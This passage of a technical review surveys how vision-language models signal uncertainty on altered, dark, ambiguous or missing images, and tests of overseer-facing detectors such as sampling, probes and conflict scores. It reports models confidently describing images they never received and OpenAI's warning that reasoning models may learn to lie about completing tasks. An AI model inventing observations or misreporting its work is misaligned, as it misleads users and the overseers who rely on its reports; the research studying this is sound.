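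| Average stated confidence | 84.7% | 97.8% |
| Lowest possible average confidence in wrong answers | 81.0% | 97.3% |

The last row follows from the two averages. If a model has accuracy $a$ and average confidence $\bar{c}$, its average confidence in wrong answers is lowest when it states 100% for every right one:

$$\bar{c}_{\text{wrong}} \geq \frac{\bar{c} - a}{1 - a}.$$

For Sonnet 3.7, this gives (0.978 − 0.162) / (1 − 0.162), or about 0.97. Expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least 0.65 for o4-mini and 0.82 for Sonnet 3.7. Both are far worse than the ECEs for ordinary questions earlier in the report, which were all below 0.5.

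Both models were badly overconfident, but without their stated confidence on the unaltered pictures, these averages don't show whether their confidence fell at all. o4-mini may have stated 99% on the unaltered pictures and 85% on the altered ones, which would be a real but inadequate warning. Sonnet 3.7's confidence could hardly have fallen that much. Calculating error-detection AUROC would also require separate confidence scores for right and wrong answers.

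Results from repeated sampling are slightly more encouraging for some models. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled eight reasoned answers per question from three models, using the multiple-choice questions in *CDH-Bench* (2026). This benchmark pairs ordinary images with altered ones that show unusual numbers, attributes or relations. With eight samples rather than one, the chance of at least one right answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher, and the chance that every sample gave the usual answer was 14 to 18 points lower. On some questions, then, the samples differed enough to alert an overseer.

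Ling and colleagues conclude that the models had taken in the visual evidence but favoured the expectation. More right answers are weak support for this, because random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer in eight tries 90% of the time. Agreement among samples can also mislead. In one example, a chair floats in mid-air, but about seven of every eight samples put it on the floor. In one wrong explanation, the model described the chair's legs as resting on the rug, so reading its reasoning would have made the answer look better supported.

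Token probabilities can show how much of an answer's support remains when the image is gone. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, recorded the log-probability of each option with the image, $s_I$, and without it, $s_P$. On most kinds of altered image, when Qwen3-VL-32B and LLaVA-1.6-34B were wrong, they tended to choose the option they favoured without the image. The researchers then subtracted part of that preference:

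$$s_C(y) = s_I(y) - \lambda s_P(y).$$

They first centred both sets of scores on zero, which doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose a model gives "four" a probability of 70% and "five" 30% with the image, and 95% and 5% without it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the corrected probability of "five" is 65%, so the answer changes from "four" to "five". A fixed correction would also turn some right answers about ordinary dogs into wrong ones, so Chen and colleagues' method adjusts $\lambda$ for each question and changes an answer only when the corrected scores clearly favour another. On multiple-choice questions, it raised accuracy on altered images by 7.8 points for Qwen and 7.0 for LLaVA, while accuracy on ordinary images changed by only 0.4 points either way. The study measured accuracy, not calibration, so it doesn't show how high the probabilities of the wrong answers were.

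Wrong counts can have high token probabilities even when the picture is ordinary. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the probability of a wrong count often exceeded 90% in three models. For a photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. Under repeated sampling, though, models often switched between the right and wrong numbers, whereas the models Vo and colleagues tested rarely switched on altered images. This may be because miscounts vary from run to run while a learned expectation produces the same error each time. If so, agreement between repeated answers would be least useful where the expectation is strongest. The two studies used different models and images, so testing this explanation would require both kinds of picture in one experiment.

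### Consistent answers and high confidence

A model can keep giving the usual answer on the benchmarks without being confident in it. The open models in CounterCount always produced their most probable answer. If one of them gave "four" a probability of 55% and "five" 45% for every five-legged dog, it would answer "four" every time, but an overseer who checked every answer with a probability below 80% would catch all of these errors. If the model gave "four" 99% instead, its answers would be identical and the same check would catch none of them.

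Vo and colleagues similarly attribute o4-mini's infrequent use of tools to overconfidence. The high average confidence they measured makes this plausible, but the way developers trained the model to use tools might also be the reason. Testing the overconfidence explanation would require comparing the model's confidence on questions where it used tools with its confidence on questions where it didn't.

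The direct evidence of high stated confidence on counterfactual images therefore comes from two models released in early 2025. Newer models do better on some of the images. In Vo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time, against 44.1% for o4-mini, but it counted animal legs correctly only 4.8% of the time. The mid-2026 results for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5 cover only answers given without reasoning. Reasoning might help these models, but it raised average accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 percentage points in the four open models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with and without it.

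## Degraded, ambiguous and missing images

Most counterfactual images are clear, but models still give the usual answer. Ordinary photographs are often dark, blurred or badly compressed, and sometimes the model receives no image at all. As the evidence in an image weakens, the model's confidence should fall towards chance, which is 25% for a question with four equally likely options. In several experiments, confidence fell much less than accuracy did.

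### Dark, blurred and compressed photographs

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on 100 photographs of food. Each question offered four dishes as possible answers. Ferdous damaged every photograph in six ways (JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting and loss of resolution), each at three severity levels, and compared the models' stated confidence with the average token probability of their answers.

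Most of the image damage made little difference to Qwen2-VL-2B, which got at least 87% right in every condition except severe low light. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give, and SmolVLM's fell from 97% to 42%. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was only 0.029 lower on these dark photographs than on the originals, and its average token probability only 0.057 lower. SmolVLM's token probability fell further, from 0.935 to 0.838, but it was still about 42 points overconfident. When asked for a confidence, SmolVLM stated one in only 1 of 15 attempts across three different prompts.

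The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated Qwen2-VL-2B's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
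| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Each condition had 100 photographs, so an accuracy of 99% means one wrong answer. The AUROC of 0.92 on undamaged photographs shows only that this answer had a lower token probability than 92% of the right ones. The conditions with seven to thirteen errors provide better evidence, which also favours token probability. In severe low light, with 78 errors, token probability no longer had an advantage.

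It is unclear how far accuracy falls on dark images. A companion study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), reports 60% accuracy instead of 22% for the same model at the same level of darkness, and neither study explains the difference. Even at 60% accuracy, a stated confidence of 87% would be 27 points too high.

Ferdous also tried to correct the stated confidence with temperature scaling, fitted on undamaged photographs. The model's stated confidence on those was about 90% and its accuracy was 99%, so the best correction was to raise its confidence. The fitted temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which turns 90% into 98.8%. This lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002 on undamaged photographs. On the darkest ones, where the model was already far too confident, it made the overconfidence worse and raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756.

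In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test that measured accuracy but not confidence. Fourteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, answered 273 questions that came with text, sound and either a picture or video. The researchers degraded these sources and had people discard any images and sounds that had become uninterpretable. Heavy visual noise lowered accuracy by about 11 points on average, while heavy blur, low resolution and changes in brightness or exposure lowered it by only about one or two.

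These results suggest that noise may have contributed as much as darkness to the collapse in Ferdous's low-light condition, which also added random noise to the photographs. But the brightness result is less certain than the noise result, because people discarded about half of the images with the most heavily altered brightness, and the ones they kept were probably easier.

Unexpectedly, when the image was very noisy, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may use the remaining visual evidence differently when the text is visibly broken. Whatever the reason, an overseer can't assume that the inputs that look worst will produce the most errors.

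### Model size and a threshold set on clear images

A developer with limited memory can choose between a small model at full precision and a larger quantized model, which stores each of its numbers in fewer bits. Ferdous's companion study compares three versions of Qwen2-VL on the same damaged photographs. The table gives averages over the undamaged photographs and all 18 kinds of damage.

| | 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 7 billion parameters, 4-bit |
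|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, token probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantization lowered the small model's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but made its token probabilities much less useful for detecting errors. The larger model's token probabilities detected errors better than the small model's had before quantization. Its stated confidence was still a weak guide to whether its answers were correct, so the poor results for stated confidence are not limited to very small models.

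The small 16-bit model shows why Ferdous prefers AUROC to ECE. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, which looks better than the 0.053 for its token probabilities. The ECE was low because the model stated about 90% nearly every time and was right about 90% of the time, as in the earlier example of a constant 90.5%. But Ferdous calculated AUROC separately for each kind of damage, and that wouldn't show whether the model's confidence was too high on every dark photograph.

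A test with a fixed threshold can reveal both faults. Ferdous set a token-probability threshold for each model so that it answered 90% of the questions about undamaged photographs, then applied the same threshold to damaged ones. In severe low light, the larger model answered only 39% of the questions, all correctly. The quantized small model answered 65% of the questions about photographs with severe glare and got almost a fifth of those wrong.

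The larger model's token probabilities therefore fell when they should have. With only 39 answers, though, finding no errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Ferdous still recommends checking an image's quality before the model receives it, because even the larger model's accuracy fell to 80% in severe low light. Developers can also train a model on damaged images so that the model's confidence follows image quality more closely.

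### Altering the image to expose doubt

Semantic entropy is a standard measure of how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Like other checks based on repeated sampling, it does not detect the error if the model repeats the same wrong answer.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, explain how this can happen. Repeated sampling varies only the choice of words, while the model's reading of the image stays the same. If that reading gives "pouch" a probability of 99%, ten samples will all be "pouch" about 90% of the time, even if the object is a bag.

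To test the explanation, the researchers took questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly about pictures designed to contradict learned expectations. They converted the model's internal representation of each part of the picture into probabilities over words, and used the entropy of these probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty about what the picture showed. When entropy was low, the model gave similar wrong answers each time it was sampled. Adding slight noise to the picture made the answers vary more. The increase was modest, and in one of the four combinations of model and dataset it was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

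Rewording the question also makes answers vary, so a model that is sensitive to wording could seem unsure about a clear picture. Ta and colleagues combined several rewordings of each question with several noisy copies of its image, then grouped the answers by meaning. For Qwen2.5-VL, the most common rewording in each group accounted for an average of 54% of the group's answers, while the most common copy of the image accounted for 39%. The wording therefore influenced the answers more than the noise did, though stronger noise would presumably have given the image more influence.

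Visual Semantic Entropy, the method that Ta and colleagues propose, leaves the question unchanged. It makes ten copies of the image with light random noise and samples one answer for each. A separate language model helps group the answers by meaning, and the most central answer in each group represents it. If group $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the answers and has the representative $p_k$, and $d$ measures the distance in meaning between two answers, then the uncertainty is

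$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'}).$$

Suppose six answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket". Let the distance be 0.4 between "pouch" and "bag", 0.3 between "pouch" and "pocket", and 0.5 between "bag" and "pocket". The uncertainty is 0.21. With nine answers of "pouch" and one of "bag", it would be 0.072, and with ten identical answers it would be zero. Different wordings of the same answer add no uncertainty if the method puts them in the same group.

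The table shows how well the method separated right answers from wrong ones. The questions in A-OKVQA are about everyday photographs and require general knowledge. ViLP pairs ordinary pictures with ones that contradict what the question suggests.

| Images | Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
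| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| A-OKVQA | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.700 | 0.746 | 0.798 |
| ViLP | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| ViLP | Gemma 3 4B | 0.503 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Vo and colleagues' altered images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| Vo and colleagues' altered images | Gemma 3 4B | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

Most of the gain on A-OKVQA came from adding noise to the images, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761 with ordinary semantic entropy. The new way of measuring disagreement added another 0.022.

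These results also do not fully support the idea that agreement between repeated answers is least useful when a model has a strong learned expectation. For Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy worked about as well on Vo and colleagues' images of five-legged animals and altered logos as on everyday photographs, but it was nearly useless on ViLP.

The method probably measures more than how ambiguous a picture is. In a further test on A-OKVQA, AUROC was 0.791 when the noise covered only the objects mentioned in the question or answer, and 0.752 when it covered only the rest of the picture. Ta and colleagues take the strong results for the relevant objects as evidence that the method detects visual ambiguity. But noise in the rest of the picture also did better than ordinary sampling, so part of the score may reflect how easily any disturbance changes the model's answer. An overseer can still use the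 score to find errors, but a high score doesn't show that a clearer photograph would help.

The score also ranks answers without giving the probability that any of them is right, so a developer who wanted calibrated probabilities would have to fit them using labelled examples. Each question needs eleven runs of the model, one for the original answer and ten for the noisy copies.

### Images that people read differently

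People can disagree about what a picture shows, and a model's uncertainty may not match their disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi (2026) studied this in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* using image classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list and are much simpler than VLMs. They compared eight classifiers with people's labels for small photographs of objects and faces. Each object photograph had labels from 51 people, and each face had up to ten labels for its expression.

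The classifiers' uncertainty was only loosely related to human disagreement, with rank correlations for individual classifiers of 0.24 to 0.35 for objects and 0.41 to 0.55 for faces. On 50.4% of the object photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight classifiers chose the same label while people were divided.

The percentages exaggerate the problem with these photographs, which Singh and Pakrashi treat as a critical failure. An object photograph counted as divided if even one of 51 people dissented, and that person may have made a mistake. The label on which all eight classifiers agreed was wrong for only eight of those 5,044 object photographs, but for 103 of 1,195 faces. The correlations are fairer evidence because they reflect how much people disagreed.

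The researchers attribute the mismatch to training on a single label per image, which gives a classifier no information about how people disagree. Tao and colleagues similarly found that fitting confidence to majority labels can make it too high on inputs that people label differently. VLMs learn from much more varied text, so the correlations found for these classifiers may not apply to VLMs.

### Images that never arrive

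*MIRAGE* tests what models do when the image is missing. The researchers wrote 200 questions, such as which type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them without an image or any hint that one was missing. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average, more than 60% of the time, they described details of the absent image without expressing doubt. When the researchers added instructions common in benchmark prompts, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

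The invented details included licence plates, expiry dates and medical findings. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of nonexistent medical image, 200 times for each kind. It often named serious conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack, but the diagnosis varied from run to run. Repeated sampling might therefore reveal that an image is missing even when each reply sounds certain, although the study did not test this. Probing the model's internal states could be another check. A simpler option is for the software to confirm that an image has reached the model, but a large system with several components may need that check at every step.

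Four of the models then took six standard image and video benchmarks with the images removed. On average, they kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy. Some of this accuracy comes from lucky guesses. GPT-5.1, for example, got 47.9% of the questions in MMMU-Pro right without the images and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so GPT-5.1 kept only about 45% of its advantage over guessing.

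That is still a lot for questions about pictures, and it affects calibration research because if a model can answer many of a benchmark's questions from the text, its confidence may partly reflect how easy they are to guess rather than how well it read the image. The researchers propose removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on one about microscopy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below chance, so the filter probably also selected questions that tend to mislead the models. The researchers recommend using the filtered scores only to compare models.

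GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image was missing and instructed it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, its score fell in 23 of the 30 subjects and rose in five. The researchers infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it treats the image as present, but not when it is openly guessing. Alternatively, the instruction to guess may have led the model to reason less carefully. In either case, GPT-5.1 was more accurate when it behaved as if it had the image, so training that rewards only correct answers could encourage this behaviour.

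OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, from August 2025, similarly warns that reasoning models may learn in training to lie about completing a task or to be too confident in an uncertain answer. To test for this, OpenAI removed every image from the prompts of CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

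GPT-5 was also tested in *MIRAGE*, where confident descriptions of missing images were common. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI tested GPT-5 with reasoning on questions about charts, while *MIRAGE* covered 20 subjects and included versions of some models with little or no reasoning. Prompt wording also affects the rate, which was higher with benchmark instructions. A low rate on one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a missing image in other situations.

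### A description in place of the image

A system may give a model a written description instead of the image, as Lai and Huang's staged procedure does when its arbiter receives only the witness's report. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects calibration in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*. They tested the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,500 questions about photographs. The model answered each question once with the photograph, once with its own detailed description of the photograph, and once with a picture that an image generator had made from that description.

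| Input with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| Description only | 72.3% | 0.254 |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that removing the image causes severe miscalibration. Replacing the photograph with the description lowered accuracy by 16.0 points and raised ECE by 16.6. If the model was overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 97% in both cases. The results therefore also fit a simpler account in which the model lost accuracy without becoming less confident, much as the small models did with dark images.

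More surprisingly, accuracy was 12 points higher with the generated picture than with the description. The image generator worked only from the description, so it could add correct details about the original photograph only by chance. The model seems to have been worse at using the same information in written form, perhaps because its developers had trained it to answer questions with an image present.

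This weakness may be smaller in newer models. On exam questions that need no image, LLaVA got 39.8% right, while Vicuna, the language model it was built on, got 53.9%. LLaVA's ECE was 0.42 and Vicuna's was 0.20. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, released in 2025, was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than its corresponding language model, and its ECE was 0.078, compared with 0.034 for the language model.

Kim and colleagues also trained an add-on that uses the question's text to compute a substitute for a missing image. When they removed every image from a set of science questions, LLaVA's ECE was 0.377 without the add-on and 0.094 with it. Accuracy with the add-on was 56.8%, slightly higher than the 54.5% with the real images. The add-on must therefore do more than replace the missing images, and it may have made the model better at multiple-choice questions. It might improve average calibration, but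 it wouldn't alert an overseer to a missing image.

### Whether models decline to answer

When a picture doesn't settle a question, declining to answer may be the most useful reply. *Knowing When Not to Answer* shows that how often models decline depends heavily on the prompt and the type of problem. The researchers took university-level questions with figures and questions about long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable, for instance by masking part of a figure, darkening it or hiding a page.

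The table shows how often three models declined to answer the unanswerable questions. The ordinary prompt allowed them to decline, and the strong prompt also stated consequences for wrong answers.

| Model | Figures, ordinary prompt | Figures, strong prompt | Documents, ordinary prompt | Documents, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 41.7% | 17.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 37.2% | 2.0% | 53.5% |
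| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 37.9% |

Under the strong prompt, the models declined unanswerable questions much more often than answerable ones. The published rates imply that Sonnet 4.5 declined about 42% of the unanswerable questions about figures and about 5% of the answerable ones. For GPT-5, the rates were 37% and about 11%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by at most 6.5 points. The models could therefore often recognize that the evidence was insufficient, but they seldom declined for that reason under the ordinary prompt.

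How often a model declined to answer also depended on what was wrong. The researchers tested this with Sonnet 4.5, using the strong prompt and having it reason before answering. It declined 78.5% of questions they had rewritten to ask for something the figure could not show, 43.3% when they blurred, darkened or covered the figure, and 26.2% when they masked or cropped out the part that mattered. In documents, it declined 86.4% of questions when they removed the evidence, but 37.6% when they added a contradiction, such as a false caption.

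According to the researchers, models decline to answer when a defect is obvious but try to work out an answer when damaged evidence is still present. This fits the models' overconfidence on very dark photographs. It seems to conflict with their confident descriptions of missing images, but the prompts in *MIRAGE* did not encourage models to decline. Some masked figures may also have left enough information for a reasonable guess. The researchers used VLMs to check that the altered questions were unanswerable, and people reviewed samples of 200 from each set.

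Stated confidence was more useful here than in Ferdous's experiments, at least for GPT-5. In a separate condition, the researchers asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and treated a rating of 3 or lower as declining to answer. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 then declined 58.6% of unanswerable document questions, up from 2.0%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only 1.2 points. It declined 39.0% of unanswerable questions about figures, up from 4.9%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell by 5.5 points. The gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL, which declined 8.3% of the unanswerable questions about figures. The researchers chose the threshold using the same questions, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

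Repeated sampling was less helpful. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 each question ten times and counted it as declining if no answer had a majority. On figures, this worked slightly worse than declining at random, as one would expect if the model often repeated the same answer to a question that could not be answered from the figure.

Prompting Sonnet 4.5 to consider whether the evidence was available before it answered worked best on figures. With this prompt, the model declined 62.8% of the unanswerable questions about figures and answered 64.3% of the answerable ones correctly, slightly more than when it never declined. On documents, it declined 82.8% of the unanswerable questions but answered only 46.4% of the answerable ones correctly, about 20 percentage points lower than when it never declined.

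## Signs of conflict inside the model

A VLM that answers "blue" without mentioning the caption's "red" may still represent both colours in its internal states. Hua and colleagues could tell from models' internal states whether a picture and its caption matched, even when the models' answers often followed the wrong source. If such traces are common and a developer can read them, an overseer could be warned of a conflict that the reply omits. The evidence comes from open models, since outside researchers can't read the internal states of commercial ones.

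### Two answers in the same model

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on its recoloured objects. The researchers asked two questions about each picture, such as what colour this strawberry is and what colour strawberries usually are. When asked for the usual colour, the models were right more than 90% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 18 to 56% of the time with a recoloured one, because they tended to name the colour they saw. With five-legged animals, the models usually gave the expected answer instead, perhaps because a colour is much easier to see than a count.

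To find where the two answers compete, the researchers kept only the pictures on which a model had answered both questions as intended. They ran the model on each question, recorded the output of every component at the last position of the prompt, and copied one component's output from one run into the other. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the visible one. The effect of copying a component is

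$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{after copying}} - \Delta_{\text{receiving run}}}{\Delta_{\text{source run}} - \Delta_{\text{receiving run}}}.$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is 4 when the question is about strawberries in general and −6 when it is about the picture. If copying one component from the picture run into the general run lowers $\Delta$ from 4 to −1, then $R$ is 0.5, because the drop of 5 is half of the 10-point difference between the runs.

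Only 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Copying a head's output from the picture run restored the visible colour in 27 to 74% of cases. Copying in the other direction restored the usual colour in at most 2.6% of cases. The researchers then zeroed the outputs of all the heads that promoted the switch.

| Model | Right about the usual colour of a recoloured object | Usual-colour answers that changed without the heads | Visible-colour answers that changed without the heads |
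|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

When a model answered "red", the blue in the picture was usually still available to it, and it answered "blue" once a few attention heads stopped contributing. The researchers conclude that the model defaults to the visible colour and needs an extra step to give the expected one.

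The two runs use different questions, so the heads may be responding to the word "usually" rather than resolving a conflict, as the researchers acknowledge. They also varied the picture while keeping the question fixed. Removing the heads identified this way changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of visible-colour answers, so answers based on the image depend on particular heads more than the table suggests. The study did not measure confidence. It also doesn't show that the models detect a contradiction, since a model can have two answers available without marking them as incompatible.

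*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar competition using unfinished sentences. Given only the words "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78%. When a picture of a wolf howling at the sun was added, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" got 26%. In Gemma 3 12B, the picture lowered "moon" from 100% to 0.02% and raised "sun" to 44%. Anyone monitoring the probabilities would have seen "moon" still close behind "sun" in LLaVA but almost gone in Gemma. The probability of "sun" is not a clean measure of doubt in either model, because "daylight" would also fit the picture.

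Ortu and colleagues picked the 20 attention heads that most favoured the expected word and the 20 that most favoured the word matching the picture. They increased the expectation heads' attention to text and reduced the picture heads' attention to the image. LLaVA then favoured the expected word in 74% of cases, up from 27%. The opposite adjustment lowered the share from 27% to 16%. Adjusting 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

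Both studies trace the competition to a small number of attention heads in late layers. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, removing heads mostly moved answers towards the picture, while Ortu and colleagues moved answers both towards it and away from it. The results are compatible, because Ortu and colleagues also weakened the heads that carry the picture's answer. Weakening those heads did not change accuracy on ordinary questions about whether an object is present, so they infer that the heads matter specifically in conflicts. But such questions may be easy enough for other heads to handle.

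An overseer could also use the picture heads to decide where to look. In 20 images on which the researchers had outlined the odd object, Gemma's picture heads typically gave it 4.4 times as much attention as the background. The ratio was 1.7 for a standard gradient-based method.

### Training a probe to find conflicts

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used probes on three open models that write out long reasoning. The study collected more than 7,500 pieces of reasoning about inputs that created a conflict between two of three sources of information, namely the picture, the text and the model's learned expectations. A language model marked the passages where the reasoning relied on incompatible facts, and the probe had to predict those marks from the internal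 state at each token.

Simple linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 for each type of conflict when the researchers took the highest score within each marked passage. The probes did much worse at classifying individual tokens. In one breakdown, the probe missed 46.6% of the tokens in conflict and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Conflict tokens made up about 4 to 7% of the reasoning, and at 5%, roughly four out of five flagged tokens would be false alarms.

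For whole inputs, the probe identified every conflict between text and expectation in two of the models. Those inputs were not visual, though, so the probe may have recognized the kind of input instead of the conflict. A bigger limitation is that the labels came from the written reasoning, so someone reading that reasoning could find the same conflicts. The probe might still help when the overseer can't see the reasoning, since Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the flaws identified in models' reasoning never appeared in the reply.

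A model's internal states may also show no sign of a conflict in the input because the model misread the picture. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, the models favoured the intended answer in 92 to 96% of cases when they had only the text, but in 69 to 91% when they had only the image. Ambiguous pictures may partly explain the lower figures for images.

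### Evidence for and against each word

Conflict can also be calculated without training a probe. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Dempster-Shafer theory to the last step of a VLM's computation. Just before the model picks a token, its output layer multiplies a list of numbers, called features, by fixed weights to score every possible token. Each feature therefore raises or lowers each token's score.

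The method treats feature $i$ as evidence of weight $e_{ij}$ about word $j$, positive if it supports the word and negative if it opposes it. It derives these weights from the output layer, choosing the smallest ones that fit so as not to overstate the evidence. It then adds up the support and the opposition for each word separately:

$$e_j^+ = \sum_i \max(0, e_{ij}), \qquad e_j^- = \sum_i \max(0, -e_{ij}).$$

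A total weight $e$ becomes a mass of $1 - \exp(-e)$, so a weight of 2 gives a mass of 0.865 and leaves the rest uncommitted. Dempster's rule combines the masses across words into a degree of support $\eta_j^+$ and a degree of opposition $\eta_j^-$ for each word. Conflict (CF) and ignorance (IG) are

$$\text{CF} = \sum_j \eta_j^+ \eta_j^-, \qquad \text{IG} = \sum_j \exp(-e_j^-).$$

Conflict is high when the same word has both strong support and strong opposition. Ignorance is high when there is little evidence against any word. The table applies the formulas to a model with only two words, "red" and "blue", where strong evidence has a weight of 2.

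| Evidence | Conflict | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for "red" and strong against "red" | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Strong for "red" and strong against "blue" | 0 | 1.14 |
| None | 0 | 2 |

Ignorance counts only opposing evidence, so strong support for "red" with nothing against either word would also score 2. The score for a full reply is the average over its tokens.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on four small open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. The errors it had to detect included invented objects or relations, harmful replies to manipulative prompts, mistakes on images that an attacker had subtly altered, and mistakes on images of unfamiliar style or quality. The table gives the AUROC for each kind, averaged over the models. HiddenDetect is an existing method that looks for signs of refusal in internal states.

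| Measure | Invented content | Manipulative prompts | Attacked images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.585 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.629 | 0.668 | 0.636 | 0.561 |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.742 | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.666 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.697 | 0.735 | 0.717 | 0.667 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.703 | 0.752 | 0.678 | 0.694 |
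| Conflict | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.836 | 0.894 |
| Ignorance | 0.657 | 0.665 | 0.861 | 0.948 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that conflict is better at detecting invented content and ignorance is better at detecting errors on unfamiliar images. The averages support this, although conflict also did well on unfamiliar images, and in InternVL2.5 ignorance detected invented content much better than conflict did (0.768 against 0.611). For invented content, conflict outperformed the entropy of token probabilities by only 0.019.

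The results on unfamiliar images, where AUROC reached 0.999 in two models, need a further check because the questions had yes-or-no answers. If most of the right answers were the same word, a score that only differed between "yes" and "no" would look like an excellent error detector. Calculating AUROC separately for each answer would show whether this explains the results.

"Conflict" here means that features disagree about a word, whatever their source. Either a clash between image and text or a hard question about a single picture could produce it. If a false caption has changed what the model takes from the image, the features may agree and conflict may be low. The closest test of image-text conflict used pictures with misleading words written on them. Huang and colleagues pooled its results with those for the manipulative prompts, and on the combined set conflict was barely better than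 HiddenDetect.

Calculating conflict added about 1% to the time of a plain answer and calculating ignorance about 5%, whereas sampling ten answers took about nine times as long as one. The scores also provide information that the models' own choices did not. On the questions about invented content, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong 27% of the time and InternVL2.5 31%. When the researchers added the option "None of the above" and told the models to choose it if unsure, Qwen2.5-VL did so less than 5% of the time and InternVL2.5 0.5%. A developer could therefore detect some errors from the internal scores, but this doesn't show that the models could have reported those errors themselves.

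### Whether the answer used the image

A model can also ignore an image it has received. *MIRAGE* showed that models describe images they were never given, and Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the same behaviour when the image is present. They ran two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without the image. They labelled the reply given with the image a "mirage" if the reply without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "not a mirage" if the reply without it was that the image was missing. They left out unclear cases.

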